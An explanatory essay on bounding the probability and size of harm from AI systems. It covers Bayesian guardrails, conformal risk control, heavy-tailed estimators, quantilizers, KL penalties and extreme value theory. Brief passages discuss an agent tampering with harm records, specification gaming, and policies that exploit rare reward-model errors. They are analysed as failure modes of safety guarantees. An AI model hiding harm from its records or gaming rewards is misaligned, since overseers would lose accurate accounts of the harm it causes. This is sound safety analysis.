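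With a very small c, the second theorem's guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With c close to 1, it rarely blocked an action, and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as the ordinary Bayesian estimate, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first theorem's guardrail was about as cautious as the second's with a small c, even though the data violated its assumption of independence.

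Even here, the guarantee requires a c below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence, because each theory's prior weight is 1/1,024. With large values of c, the guardrail in the experiments usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

They also included a guardrail that used the true theory. It kept explosions near zero when the permitted probability of an explosion per action was small enough, but not when it was 10%. If every action carries a 10% risk, 25 actions carry a 93% risk of at least one explosion. The limit for each action therefore has to be much stricter than the risk people would accept over an agent's lifetime.

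### The true theory has to be on the list

Both theorems require the true theory to have positive prior weight. The experiment always meets this requirement because the hidden digits match one of the 1,024 theories, so it cannot show what happens when the requirement fails. An appendix to the paper gives an example in which a coin is fair but only two theories have prior weight, one in which the coin favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. The plausibilities swing back and forth forever, and each false theory in turn becomes nearly certain.

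This condition is hard to accept for an agent in the open world. We could know that some theory on the list is right about everything relevant to harm only if we already understood how the agent can cause harm, which is most of the safety problem. A missing theory is also most likely to concern the events that matter most, because nobody has seen them yet.

Bengio and colleagues state this condition and note that, for independent data, if the truth is missing, plausibility concentrates on the theories closest to it. This offers limited reassurance because closeness is measured across all predictions, so a theory can be excellent on everyday events while badly underestimating the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster. Among the open problems, they suggest bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong before a risky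 decision. Such bounds might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything, but the paper doesn't derive any.

In a blog post on the work, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio describes the assumption as a "sufficiently broad prior". He expects more computing power to improve the approach by bringing the estimates closer to the exact Bayesian answer. But if the prior gives the true theory no weight, even the exact answer has no guarantee.

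The paper is more encouraging about tampering. An agent might learn to stop harm from being recorded instead of avoiding the harm. "Harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" are two theories that predict the same data until the first successful tampering. With a small enough c, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until then. If tampering itself counts as harm, the guardrail has a chance to block the first attempt.

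### Quantiles and the losses beyond them

A limit on a quantile reflects the size of the losses without requiring them to be bounded. To set an upper limit on the 99th percentile of loss, the tester sorts the observed losses and takes one of the largest. The largest of n independent losses falls below the true 99th percentile only if every loss does, which has a probability of at most 0.99ⁿ. This probability drops below 5% at n = 299, so the largest of 299 losses is a valid upper limit with 95% confidence. With 1,000 losses, the fifth largest is enough for the same confidence.

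The calculation uses only the order of the losses, so it works equally well for cents and for billions of dollars. It is the rule of three with a threshold taken from the data instead of fixed in advance, so it has the same limits. With n cases, it can bound the loss for at most about 1 − 3/n of uses. It also ignores how large the losses above the threshold are. If the four largest of the 1,000 losses were a million times bigger, the fifth largest would not change.

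CVaR does depend on those four losses, so it needs an assumption about the tail. The average of the worst 1% of losses is at least as large as the average of all losses, so any upper limit on CVaR is also an upper limit on the mean. Data alone cannot give an upper limit on the mean, so they cannot give one on CVaR.

Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extended conformal risk control to CVaR. They use the fact that, for a worst share s and any number t,

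CVaR ≤ t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / s,

with equality for the best choice of t. The right-hand side is an ordinary average of a transformed loss, so the tester can transform every past loss in this way and apply the usual rule. The value of t has to come from separate data. If the losses rise steadily as the setting becomes less cautious, so do the transformed ones, which the proof requires.

The method assumes that no loss ever exceeds a known ceiling B, which may depend on the setting. The transformation also raises this ceiling, because dividing by s = 0.01 multiplies the part of B above t by 100. With 999 harmless cases and a ceiling of $1 million, conformal risk control gives a limit of $1,000 for the mean. For the worst 1%, the lowest limit it can give is $100,000, at t = 0. Lowering that limit to $1,000 would take almost 100,000 harmless cases.

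Yeh and colleagues also prove a version for CVaR that allows some losses to fall as the system becomes less cautious. It is useful only if the developer starts from a lowest setting at which no single loss could exceed the tolerance.

The training in the title addresses a different problem, which is that choosing a safe setting only after training, as developers usually do, can make a model much less useful. A tumour detector, for example, may have to flag a lot of healthy tissue to avoid missing tumours. Yeh and colleagues instead split each batch of training data in two. They use one part to choose the safe setting and the other to measure performance at that setting, and the training step takes into account how changing the model would change the setting. In their experiments, this improved average performance under the same risk limits, both for outlining tumours and for running a battery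 that stores electricity for profit.

In the tumour task, the loss is a share of pixels, so it cannot exceed 1. The battery's losses are in money, so their upper limit has to come from facts about the battery and its market, such as how much electricity it can hold and how far prices can move.

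## Which guarantees work with a weaker assumption than a bound?

A tester who cannot name a largest possible loss may still be able to argue that very large losses are rare enough to keep some moment of the loss below a stated limit. The moment of order 1 + r, for some r above zero, is the average of the loss raised to the power 1 + r, so r = 1 gives the second moment. This assumption is weaker than a bound because a loss that never exceeds B has a limit on every moment, and the second moment can be limited even when the loss has no largest value.

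Such a limit is enough for a guarantee. By the rule of three, n harmless uses limit the frequency of harm to about 3/n at 95% confidence. If the moment of order 1 + r is at most u, Hölder's inequality then gives

average loss ≤ u^(1/(1+r)) × (3/n)^(r/(1+r)).

With r = 1 and u = 1.2 million (in squared dollars), the formula limits the average loss to about $1.90 per use after a million harmless uses. For a loss with a known maximum B, the formula approaches the earlier limit of 3B/n as r grows.

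### Estimating an average that a few losses dominate

When the sample does contain harm, the tester has to estimate the average harm. If the tester knows only the standard deviation σ, the best general guarantee for the sample average is that, with probability 1 − δ, its error is at most roughly σ/√(nδ). *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) surveys three estimators whose error margins grow far more slowly as δ shrinks.

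To compute the truncated mean, the tester splits the data in half and uses the first half to set a lower and an upper cutoff. At 95% confidence, these are about the 27th smallest and 27th largest losses, whatever the sample size. In the second half, the tester replaces every loss beyond a cutoff with that cutoff, then takes the average.

For median-of-means, the tester divides the losses at random into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Here is an invented sample of 15 losses:

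| Group | Losses, in dollars | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 5, 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, 1, 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 6,000 | 2,001 |
| 5 | 0, 4, 2 | 2 |

The ordinary average is $403 and the median of the group averages is $4. With m losses in a group, the group's average is within 2σ/√m of the true average with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off than that only if at least half of the group averages are. With k groups, the probability of that is at most e^(−k/8), so 24 groups are enough for 95% confidence.

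Olivier Catoni's 2012 estimator modifies the ordinary average, which is the number y at which the differences between the losses and y add up to zero. The tester multiplies each difference by a scale factor, then shrinks large results by replacing each positive result x with ln(1 + x + x²/2), and does the same for negative results, keeping the minus sign. A result of 1,000 then counts as only about 13. The estimate is the y at which the shrunken differences add up to zero. The scale factor depends on σ, so the tester needs σ, or an upper limit on it, before computing the estimate.

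The next table compares the proven margins of error for large n, in multiples of σ/√n:

| Estimator | 95% confidence | 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 4.5 | 1,000 |
| Truncated mean | 29 | 51 |
| Median-of-means | 9.8 | 21 |
| Catoni's estimator | 2.7 | 5.4 |

At 95% confidence, the ordinary average has a better guarantee than two of the three alternatives. The alternatives are more useful when the tester wants near certainty.

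They also reduce the influence of the losses that a safety tester worries about. If a $6,000 loss really happens once in 15 uses, the true average is over $400, and the estimate of $4 is about a hundred times too low. The theorem is still correct, because σ would then be about $1,500 and the margin for groups of three about $1,700, which covers the error. A tester who reports the estimate without that margin would badly mislead a regulator.

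If the variance is infinite but the moment of order 1 + r is finite, the error of median-of-means shrinks in proportion to n^(−r/(1+r)). Lugosi and Mendelson give a matching lower bound, so no estimator can have a better rate.

| Finite moment | Error shrinks as | Data needed for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 (finite variance) | n^(−1/2) | 100 times as much |
| r = 0.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
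| r = 0.1 | n^(−1/11) | 10¹¹ times |

A Pareto distribution has finite moments only of orders below its tail index. With an index of 1.13, for example, r has to be below 0.13, and reducing the error tenfold takes at least about 500 million times as much data. For the indices below 1 that researchers fitted to wars, epidemics and data breaches, no r works unless a ceiling cuts off the tail.

### Somebody still has to know the limit

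A tester can compute the median-of-means without knowing σ, but its margin of error contains σ, and data alone cannot put an upper limit on σ. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2023) constructs intervals that stay valid even if the tester checks the results after every case and stops at any point, which suits a system already in use. In the paper's experiments, these intervals are about as narrow as ones that assume much lighter tails. Another version handles infinite variance and is tried on Pareto data with a tail index of 1.8. But the tester must supply an upper limit on some moment for every version, and Wang and Ramdas point out that the Bahadur–Savage theorem makes this unavoidable.

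The assumption therefore concerns how often large losses occur rather than how large the largest can be. If the moment of order 1 + r is at most u, then by Markov's inequality a loss of x or more has a probability of at most u/x^(1+r). A tester who enters u = 1.2 million with r = 1 is claiming, among other things, that a loss of a billion dollars or more happens at most once in about 800 billion uses. The tester cannot check that claim with a million harmless trials.

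A ceiling on harm could justify the moment limit, but the limit is then nearly as sensitive to the ceiling as B itself. For the earlier example of pandemics with a tail index of 0.6 and at least 1,000 deaths each, the standard deviation is about 3 million deaths if the ceiling is 80 million deaths and about 81 million if it is 8 billion.

An argument about how losses escalate would be more useful. Suppose losses above $1,000 happen at most once in 1,000 uses. Suppose also that a loss above $1,000 has at most a 1 in 200 chance of exceeding $10,000, and that the same limit applies to each further tenfold increase, because each would require another safeguard to fail. Losses above $1,000 then add at most 200,000 to the second moment and smaller losses add at most a million, which gives the 1.2 million used above. The variance could be infinite if the chance per tenfold increase were 1 in 50,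 and the average loss could be infinite too if it were 1 in 10.

Engineers can at least argue about such a claim one safeguard at a time. It seems plausible for payment fraud, where larger transfers trigger more checks, but much less plausible for harm that spreads by itself. In the standard outbreak model, when each infected machine infects one other on average, an outbreak that reaches a given size has about a 1 in 3 chance of reaching ten times that size.

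### Learning without a known limit

Research on bandit problems has measured how much worse a learner performs when it isn't given the limit. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. Its regret is the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (Genalti and Metelli, 2026) compares the regret over T rounds with and without a known limit u on the moment of order 1 + r. When u is known, the worst-case regret grows as T^(1/(1+r)). When u is unknown and the learner balances its performance on easy and hard problems, the worst-case regret grows as T^((1+r)/(1+2r)), up to logarithmic factors. With finite variance (r = 1), these rates are T^(1/2) and T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000 against 10,000, ignoring constants and the reward scale.

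The extra regret comes from exploration. An option that has yielded little so far may still produce a rare, enormous reward, so the learner has to keep trying it. *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2023) notes that as r approaches zero, regret becomes proportional to the number of rounds even when the limit is known. The algorithm in Genalti and Metelli's positive result runs without u, but the guarantee on its regret is proportional to u^(1/(1+r)), so someone who doesn't know u can say how fast regret grows but cannot give a figure in dollars.

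In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) look for an assumption that could replace the known limit. Their condition is that leaving any event of small probability p out of the reward distribution lowers the average by at most a fixed multiple of √p times the spread of the remaining rewards. If the best option meets this condition and the learner knows its constants, the learner achieves the rates that normally require a known moment limit. Do and Nguyen also prove that any strategy with a guarantee of this type does badly on some problem whenever the best option violates the corresponding condition.

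For harm, the condition would mean that ordinary losses give some warning of extreme ones. A version of it holds for Pareto distributions with a tail index safely above 1, which produce moderately large losses as well as huge ones. Whatever multiple the tester allows, the condition fails for a system that is harmless except for one rare catastrophe, because the other losses are all zero and so have no spread.

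PAC-Bayes bounds deal with a different complication, which is that developers often choose a model after seeing its test results. The developer starts with one probability distribution over candidate models, fixed before testing, and moves to another after seeing n test losses. The further apart the two distributions are, the wider the margin. Many such bounds assume losses that are bounded or have light tails, but Pierre Alquier and Benjamin Guedj proved versions for heavy tails in 2018. If every candidate's loss has a variance of at most v, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

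average true loss ≤ average test loss + √( v(1 + χ²) / (nδ) ).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two distributions. It equals the average, under the old distribution, of the squared ratio of each model's new probability to its old one, minus 1. The developer still has to supply v. With v = 1.2 million, χ² = 3, a million tests and δ = 0.05, the margin is about $9.80.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

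A guarantee can avoid every assumption about the tail if it only compares two policies. Write p₀(a) for the probability that a trusted policy takes action a, p(a) for the new policy's probability, and L(a) for the expected loss from that action, which is never negative. If p(a) ≤ β × p₀(a) for every action, then

Σ p(a) L(a) ≤ Σ β p₀(a) L(a) = β × Σ p₀(a) L(a).

So the new policy's expected loss is at most β times the trusted policy's. The proof uses no bound on the loss, no variance and no data. The cap can't be loosened without a further assumption, because if the new policy takes some action more than β times as often as the trusted policy does, and only that action is harmful, its expected loss exceeds the limit.

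Conformal Policy Control caps the same ratio but adds B for the next case, because it aims to keep risk within a fixed tolerance rather than within a multiple of the old policy's risk.

The cap can be easy to meet. Suppose a developer draws ten answers from a trusted chatbot and delivers the one that a scoring program scores highest. A given answer can be delivered only if it is among the ten, and the chance of that is at most ten times its chance in a single draw. So β is 10, however badly the scoring program works.

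Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more general form of this idea for AI in 2016 and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the motivating example of a system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected profit, however strange. A quantilizer starts with the actions a trusted source, such as a human trader, might take, weighted by how likely the trader is to take each one. It ranks them by expected profit and picks at random, using the same weights, from the top share q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the trader, so a quantilizer that uses the top 10% has at most 10 times the trader's expected harm, and one that uses the top 1% has at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other strategy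 with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected utility.

The cap limits benefits too. If human researchers would find a particular cure once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in 10,000 attempts. The method is therefore of little use to a developer who wants a system that does things no human would think of.

The quantilizer's guarantee also gets looser over long tasks, and MIRI lists repeated decisions among the method's weaknesses. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that makes six separate decisions can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the trusted policy. If the harm comes from the whole sequence, the limit is a million times the trusted policy's harm. Choosing once among complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but the system then can't react to what happens along the way.

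*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when a designer's stated goal leaves out some effects of an action. If those effects can only be harmful, and the harm averages at most k when people act, it averages at most k/q when a quantilizer acts. If the effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, suppose half of a trader's usual actions have a hidden cost of $1 million and the other half a hidden benefit of $1 million. These effects average zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only the costly half and lose $1 million every time. The k/q bound does hold if the tester counts only harms, but the trader's average harm is then $500,000, not zero.

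Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed goals: driving a car out of a valley, making a robot hop and playing pinball. In all three, quantilizers achieved better true scores than agents trained to maximise the flawed goal. One quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of human players at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Only the pinball task met the conditions of the guarantee, and even there a neural network approximated the intended policy, so the cap may not have held exactly.

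### Why a limit on average divergence is weaker

Chatbot developers already keep new policies close to old ones, but they usually limit the average difference between them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that score well with a reward model, a program that predicts human ratings. A penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence discourages the model from moving far from the original. To compute this divergence, developers take the logarithm of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's for each action, then average it over the new policy's actions.

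Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this limit fails for heavy-tailed distributions. Given any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily large mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first. For a high threshold t and a chosen number c, the construction raises the total probability of values above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and slightly lowers all other probabilities. The values above t then contribute at least c to the mean, because each of them exceeds t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which those values became more likely. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

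The table applies this to a Pareto-distributed loss with tail index 2, minimum 1 and mean 2, using c = 100.

| Threshold t | Chance of a loss above t, before | After | Ratio | KL divergence | New average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 1 million | 0.13 | 202 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 0.01% | 100 million | 0.0017 | 202 |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001% | 10 billion | 0.00002 | 202 |

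A cap of 10 on the ratio would exclude all three rows and keep the average loss at 20 or below. For light tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average returns to its old value as the divergence goes to zero. If the loss never exceeds B, a divergence of K can raise the average by at most B√(K/2), so this guarantee also depends on B.

The paper is about rewards, and describes the danger of a policy that earns a huge score from rare errors in the reward model while being no more useful than the original. The same mathematics applies to harm, but it shows only that dangerous policies with a tiny divergence exist. Something would still have to push training towards one. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that the divergence may well grow instead of shrinking to zero.

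They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, scoring 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 written by a chatbot. Most of the results looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. A policy that used the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results are mildly reassuring about the two models' scores, but they aren't evidence about the tail of harm, because a reward model doesn't measure what happens after someone acts on an answer.

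Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents the problem for the score. But Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge losses.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues have argued for replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence. In each row of the table it is about 10,000, so a limit of 1 would rule out all of them. For tails with infinite variance, however, the same construction defeats the chi-squared divergence as well. Each measure of distance requires different knowledge about the trusted policy's losses, as the standard inequalities show (E₀ is the average under the trusted policy):

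| What the developer limits | Resulting limit on the new policy's expected loss | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio, β | β × E₀[L] | The average loss |
| Chi-squared divergence, χ² | √( (1 + χ²) × E₀[L²] ) | The second moment |
| KL divergence, K | ( K + ln E₀[e^(sL)] ) / s, for any s > 0 | How light the tail is |
| Total variation distance, V | E₀[L] + B × V | The average loss and B |

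### How harmful is the trusted policy?

Even the first row requires an upper limit on the trusted policy's average loss, and the Bahadur–Savage theorem applies to that policy too. This helps the developer only if the trusted policy has a better record or is easier to analyse. Human drivers are a good example. In the United States, road accidents kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, a figure based on trillions of miles a year, and the number of people a single crash can kill is limited. No comparable record exists for people who answer strangers' questions about pathogens.

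The comparison also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. One clerk who sends a confidential file to the wrong address causes a small problem. If a million copies of an agent do so on the same morning, they may cause a much larger one, and the clerk's record can't be used to estimate its size.

A multiple that sounds modest can be unacceptable at scale. If the trusted policy causes one death per billion uses and β is 10, the guarantee allows one death per 100 million uses, or 100 deaths a day at ten billion prompts a day.

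The limit on harm can loosen with each generation if developers use their previous model as the trusted policy, which they may want to do because it has the most relevant record. If each new model is at most 10 times as harmful as the one before, the fifth model after the original could be up to 100,000 times as harmful as the original, unless someone establishes a new limit on average harm along the way.

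## How does extreme value theory estimate losses larger than any observed?

The estimators in the previous section require the tester to set a limit on some moment of the loss and justify it without the data. Extreme value theory instead uses the largest observed losses to estimate how quickly the probability of even larger losses falls with their size. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) gives the example of the Netherlands, where engineers used the theory to decide how high to build dykes.

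### The two limit theorems

The first theorem concerns the largest loss in a block of cases. Split a long record of independent losses into blocks of n, and write Mₙ for the largest loss in a block. Suppose that after subtracting some number bₙ and dividing by some positive number aₙ, the distribution of Mₙ settles down as n grows. Then, apart from trivial cases and with suitable aₙ and bₙ, the limit is

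P( (Mₙ − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x ) → exp( −(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ) ).

The limits differ only in their shape parameter, ξ. A limit is called Weibull when ξ < 0, Gumbel when ξ = 0 (where the right-hand side becomes exp(−e^(−x))), and Fréchet when ξ > 0.

The second theorem, from the 1970s, uses every loss above a high threshold u. Under the same condition, the amounts by which losses exceed u approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution:

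P( L − u > y, given L > u ) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here ξ is the same as before, and σ is a scale that depends on u. For ξ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). The approximation becomes exact as u approaches the largest possible loss, or infinity if losses have no upper limit.

*Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) compares these results to the central limit theorem and notes that most well-known distributions meet the condition. A loss that is always either zero or exactly 8 billion deaths does not meet it and has no such limit.

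| Shape parameter ξ | Tail of the loss | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Ends at u − σ/ξ | Finite | Finite |
| 0 | Falls exponentially | Finite | Finite |
| Above 0, below 1/2 | Power law with tail index 1/ξ | Finite | Finite |
| At least 1/2, below 1 | Power law with tail index 1/ξ | Finite | Infinite |
| 1 or more | Power law with tail index 1/ξ | Infinite | Infinite |

The tail indices below 1 that researchers fitted to wars, epidemics and data breaches therefore correspond to values of ξ above 1.

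If ξ is below 1, losses above u exceed u by σ/(1 − ξ) on average. Those losses add P(L > u) × (u + σ/(1 − ξ)) to the risk. The tester's estimate of average harm therefore includes losses larger than any observed.

### Peaks over threshold

In practice, analysts mostly use the second theorem, in a procedure called peaks over threshold:

1. **Choose u.** A high threshold leaves few losses to fit, and a low one lets ordinary losses distort the estimate of the tail.
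2. **Fit ξ and σ.** The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed exceedances most probable.
3. **Check the fit.** If the generalised Pareto distribution holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The analyst can therefore raise the threshold and see whether the estimate of ξ stays about the same.
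4. **Extrapolate.** The loss that a share p of all cases exceeds is u + (σ/ξ) × ( (P(L > u)/p)^ξ − 1 ).

In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold. They advise keeping at least about 20 observations above the threshold, however large the sample. They apply many of the methods to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, which includes 3,311 days with more than 2 mm of rain. One automatic method chose a threshold of zero, another chose 13.6 mm, and a third chose 47.6 mm, which left only 54 days.

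The disagreement mattered little for the rainfall level expected once in 100 years, because the maximum likelihood estimates of it were roughly the same for all thresholds. But a 139-year record already contains about one such event. A tester who has 10,000 cases and wants to estimate the loss expected once in a million cases has to extrapolate much further.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose 1% of cases cause a loss above u = 1, in some unit of harm, and that σ = 1. The one-in-a-million loss is then the one that 1 in 10,000 exceedances surpass. The table shows how it depends on ξ:

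| ξ | Median loss among cases above u | One-in-10,000 loss | One-in-a-million loss | Addition to the average loss per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 (the limit is 6) | 0.018 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 5.6 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 19 | 199 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 100 | 10,000 | Infinite |

The four tails are similar in the middle, since half of all exceedances lie below 2 in every row. But the one-in-a-million loss varies by a factor of about 2,000. Most of the evidence about ξ comes from the few largest exceedances.

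For large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of exceedances. With 100 exceedances and an estimate of 0.5, the standard error is 0.15, so the 95% range for ξ runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. If σ is fixed at 1, the one-in-a-million loss could be from about 27 to 2,000. Samples that give a high ξ tend to give a low σ, which narrows this range slightly.

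The average loss is less uncertain in this example. Over the same range of ξ, losses above u add between 0.022 and 0.06 to the average loss per use. But with only 30 exceedances, the range for ξ would extend to 1.04, and the upper limit on the average would be infinite.

Extrapolation needs far less data than counting because it makes an assumption about the tail. By the rule of three, a tester who assumes nothing about the tail needs about 3 million cases to put an upper limit on the one-in-a-million loss. Extrapolating from 100 losses above a threshold that 1% of cases exceed takes only about 10,000 cases.

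### The Hill estimator

If the tail is a power law, there is a simpler estimate of ξ, which Bruce Hill proposed in 1975. The analyst takes the m largest losses, divides each by the next largest one, u, and averages the logarithms:

ξ ≈ (1/m) × [ ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(Xₘ/u) ].

Suppose u is $10 and the losses above it are $12, $15, $20, $40 and $160. Dividing each loss by u gives 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 16. The natural logarithms of these ratios add up to 5.44, and dividing that sum by five, the number of losses, gives an estimate of 1.09.

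For large samples, the standard error of Hill's estimate is about ξ/√m. With m = 100 exceedances and ξ = 0.5, that is 0.05, a third of the standard error of the generalised Pareto fit. The greater precision depends on the tail following a power law closely. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) explains that Hill's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimate for an exact Pareto tail, but that it can remain biased however large the sample if the tail is only roughly Pareto and the threshold rises too slowly as the sample grows.

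Adding a constant to every loss also changes the estimate. If each incident in the example also costs $10 to investigate, the threshold becomes $20, the losses become $22, $25, $30, $50 and $170, and the estimate falls from 1.09 to 0.76. That changes the implied mean loss from infinite to finite, which adding a fixed cost cannot do. The generalised Pareto fit doesn't change, because every loss still exceeds the threshold by the same amount. For the Padua rainfall, Hill's estimates of ξ were much higher than the maximum likelihood ones, and the estimated 100-year rainfall rose steadily as the analysts included more days.

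Correcting for the bias makes the estimate less precise. One corrected estimator in *Bias Reduced Peaks over Threshold Tail Estimation* (2018) can require four times as many exceedances as Hill's estimator to reach the same standard error.

### An estimated limit is not a bound

When the fitted ξ is negative, u − σ/ξ estimates the largest possible loss. This estimate doesn't establish the bound B that Hoeffding's inequality and conformal risk control require, because data alone cannot put an upper limit on the largest possible loss.

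The estimate can be badly wrong even for well-behaved data. The normal distribution has no largest value, and its limiting ξ is 0. But Belzile and Davison point out that ξ approaches this limit so slowly that it is negative for practical purposes. Just above the level that 1% of normal values exceed, the best approximation has ξ of about −0.13. This implies a maximum 5.3 standard deviations above the mean, but about one normal value in 15 million exceeds that.

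An estimated maximum can be too low, as it was for the heatwave that killed hundreds of people in the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. Two research groups fitted extreme value distributions to temperature records from before 2021, and both estimated maximums were below the heatwave's hottest temperatures, which were therefore impossible under the fitted models.

Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, blame the simplified analyses, which either treated each weather station separately or averaged over a fixed area. Their own model combines 438 stations and accounts for greenhouse gases, drought and the tendency of nearby stations to be hot at the same time. Fitted only to data up to 2020, the model gave central estimates of the maximum that were above more than 96% of the temperatures observed in the heatwave. That is a large improvement, but temperatures at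 some stations still exceeded the estimated maximum, and the researchers built the model after the heatwave had shown that the earlier ones were missing something.

### When the limit is real but remote

The world's population limits the number of deaths, but the fitted tails look as if the mean were infinite. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (Taleb and Cirillo, 2015) proposes a method that accounts for both facts.

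They first stretch the scale of losses so that the limit moves to infinity. If a is the smallest loss considered and B the largest possible, a loss x becomes

z = a − B × ln( (B − x)/(B − a) ).

This barely changes losses far below B. When B is 8 billion and a is very small, 80 million deaths become 80.4 million. It stretches larger losses much more, turning 4 billion deaths into 5.5 billion and 7.9 billion into 35 billion.

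The analyst then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the transformed losses above a threshold u. This fit may have an infinite mean without any contradiction, because the transformed losses have no limit. Finally, the analyst converts the fitted distribution back to the original scale and computes the mean there, which is always finite. With k = 1/ξ and c = kσ/B, the average loss among events above u is

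u + (B − u) × e^c × c^k × Γ(1 − k, c),

where Γ(s, c) is the integral of t^(s−1) e^(−t) from c to infinity. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the shadow mean, because it isn't directly visible in the data.

For epidemics, Cirillo and Taleb used a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which 25 of their 72 events exceed, and an upper limit of 7.7 billion. The fit gave ξ = 1.62 and σ = 1.17 million. They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with an observed average of 13.9 million for the 25 epidemics above the threshold.

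Entering their fitted values in the formula gives about 57 million instead. Their lower figure comes from using a rescaled σ that belongs to the distribution of all 72 epidemics, which in effect multiplies the average by the 35% share of epidemics above the threshold. The correction strengthens their argument that the sample average understates the risk.

The answer depends on the limit that the analyst enters. When ξ is above 1 and the limit is remote, the shadow mean grows roughly as B^(1 − 1/ξ). With ξ = 1.62, a limit ten times as high makes it about 2.4 times as large. The next table keeps the fitted ξ and σ and changes only B:

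| Largest possible death toll | Average deaths in an epidemic above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| 800 million | 23 million |
| 7.7 billion | 57 million |
| 10¹⁶ (Bostrom's lower figure for possible future people) | 13 billion |

This method is much less sensitive to the limit than the guarantees in earlier sections, which grow in proportion to B. For present populations, the effect is modest. When *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) raised the limit from 7.2 to 9 billion, the reported shadow mean rose from 36.9 to 40.4 million deaths. But if the analyst counts future generations, the choice of limit determines the estimate.

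The estimated average also depends on how the tail ends. Cutting the fitted distribution off at 7.7 billion deaths and spreading the missing probability over smaller losses gives an average of about 39 million deaths for epidemics. Counting every loss above the limit as exactly 7.7 billion gives about 64 million. Taleb and Cirillo prefer their transformation because it avoids an abrupt cutoff at the limit. No recorded epidemic came close enough to the limit to show which version is right.

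Sampling error is a larger problem than either choice. The estimate of 1.62 for epidemics has a standard error of 0.52, so the 95% range for ξ runs from about 0.6 to 2.6. With σ held fixed, that range puts the average between about 3 million and 275 million deaths. Cirillo and Taleb varied every death toll at random by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of the data, and ξ stayed above 1 each time. Moderate errors by historians therefore don't change that result, but the test doesn't measure how much the estimate would differ if history had produced a different set of 72 epidemics.

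### What the extrapolation assumes

The sampled and future losses have to come from the same stable process. If a developer gives an agent access to bank accounts halfway through the record, the exceedances come from two different tails, and the fitted ξ describes neither.

Enough of these losses must also exceed a threshold high enough for the approximation to be good. Nobody can tell directly from the data how high that threshold must be. A second function describes how fast the approximation improves as the threshold rises, but Belzile and Davison consider it extremely difficult to estimate and of no use in data analysis.

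Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, prove that no confidence interval for the tail index can be as short as possible and keep its stated reliability across a family of similar tails. They therefore widen the interval to allow for the worst bias within the family. The wider interval is valid only if the true tail belongs to the family the analyst chose.

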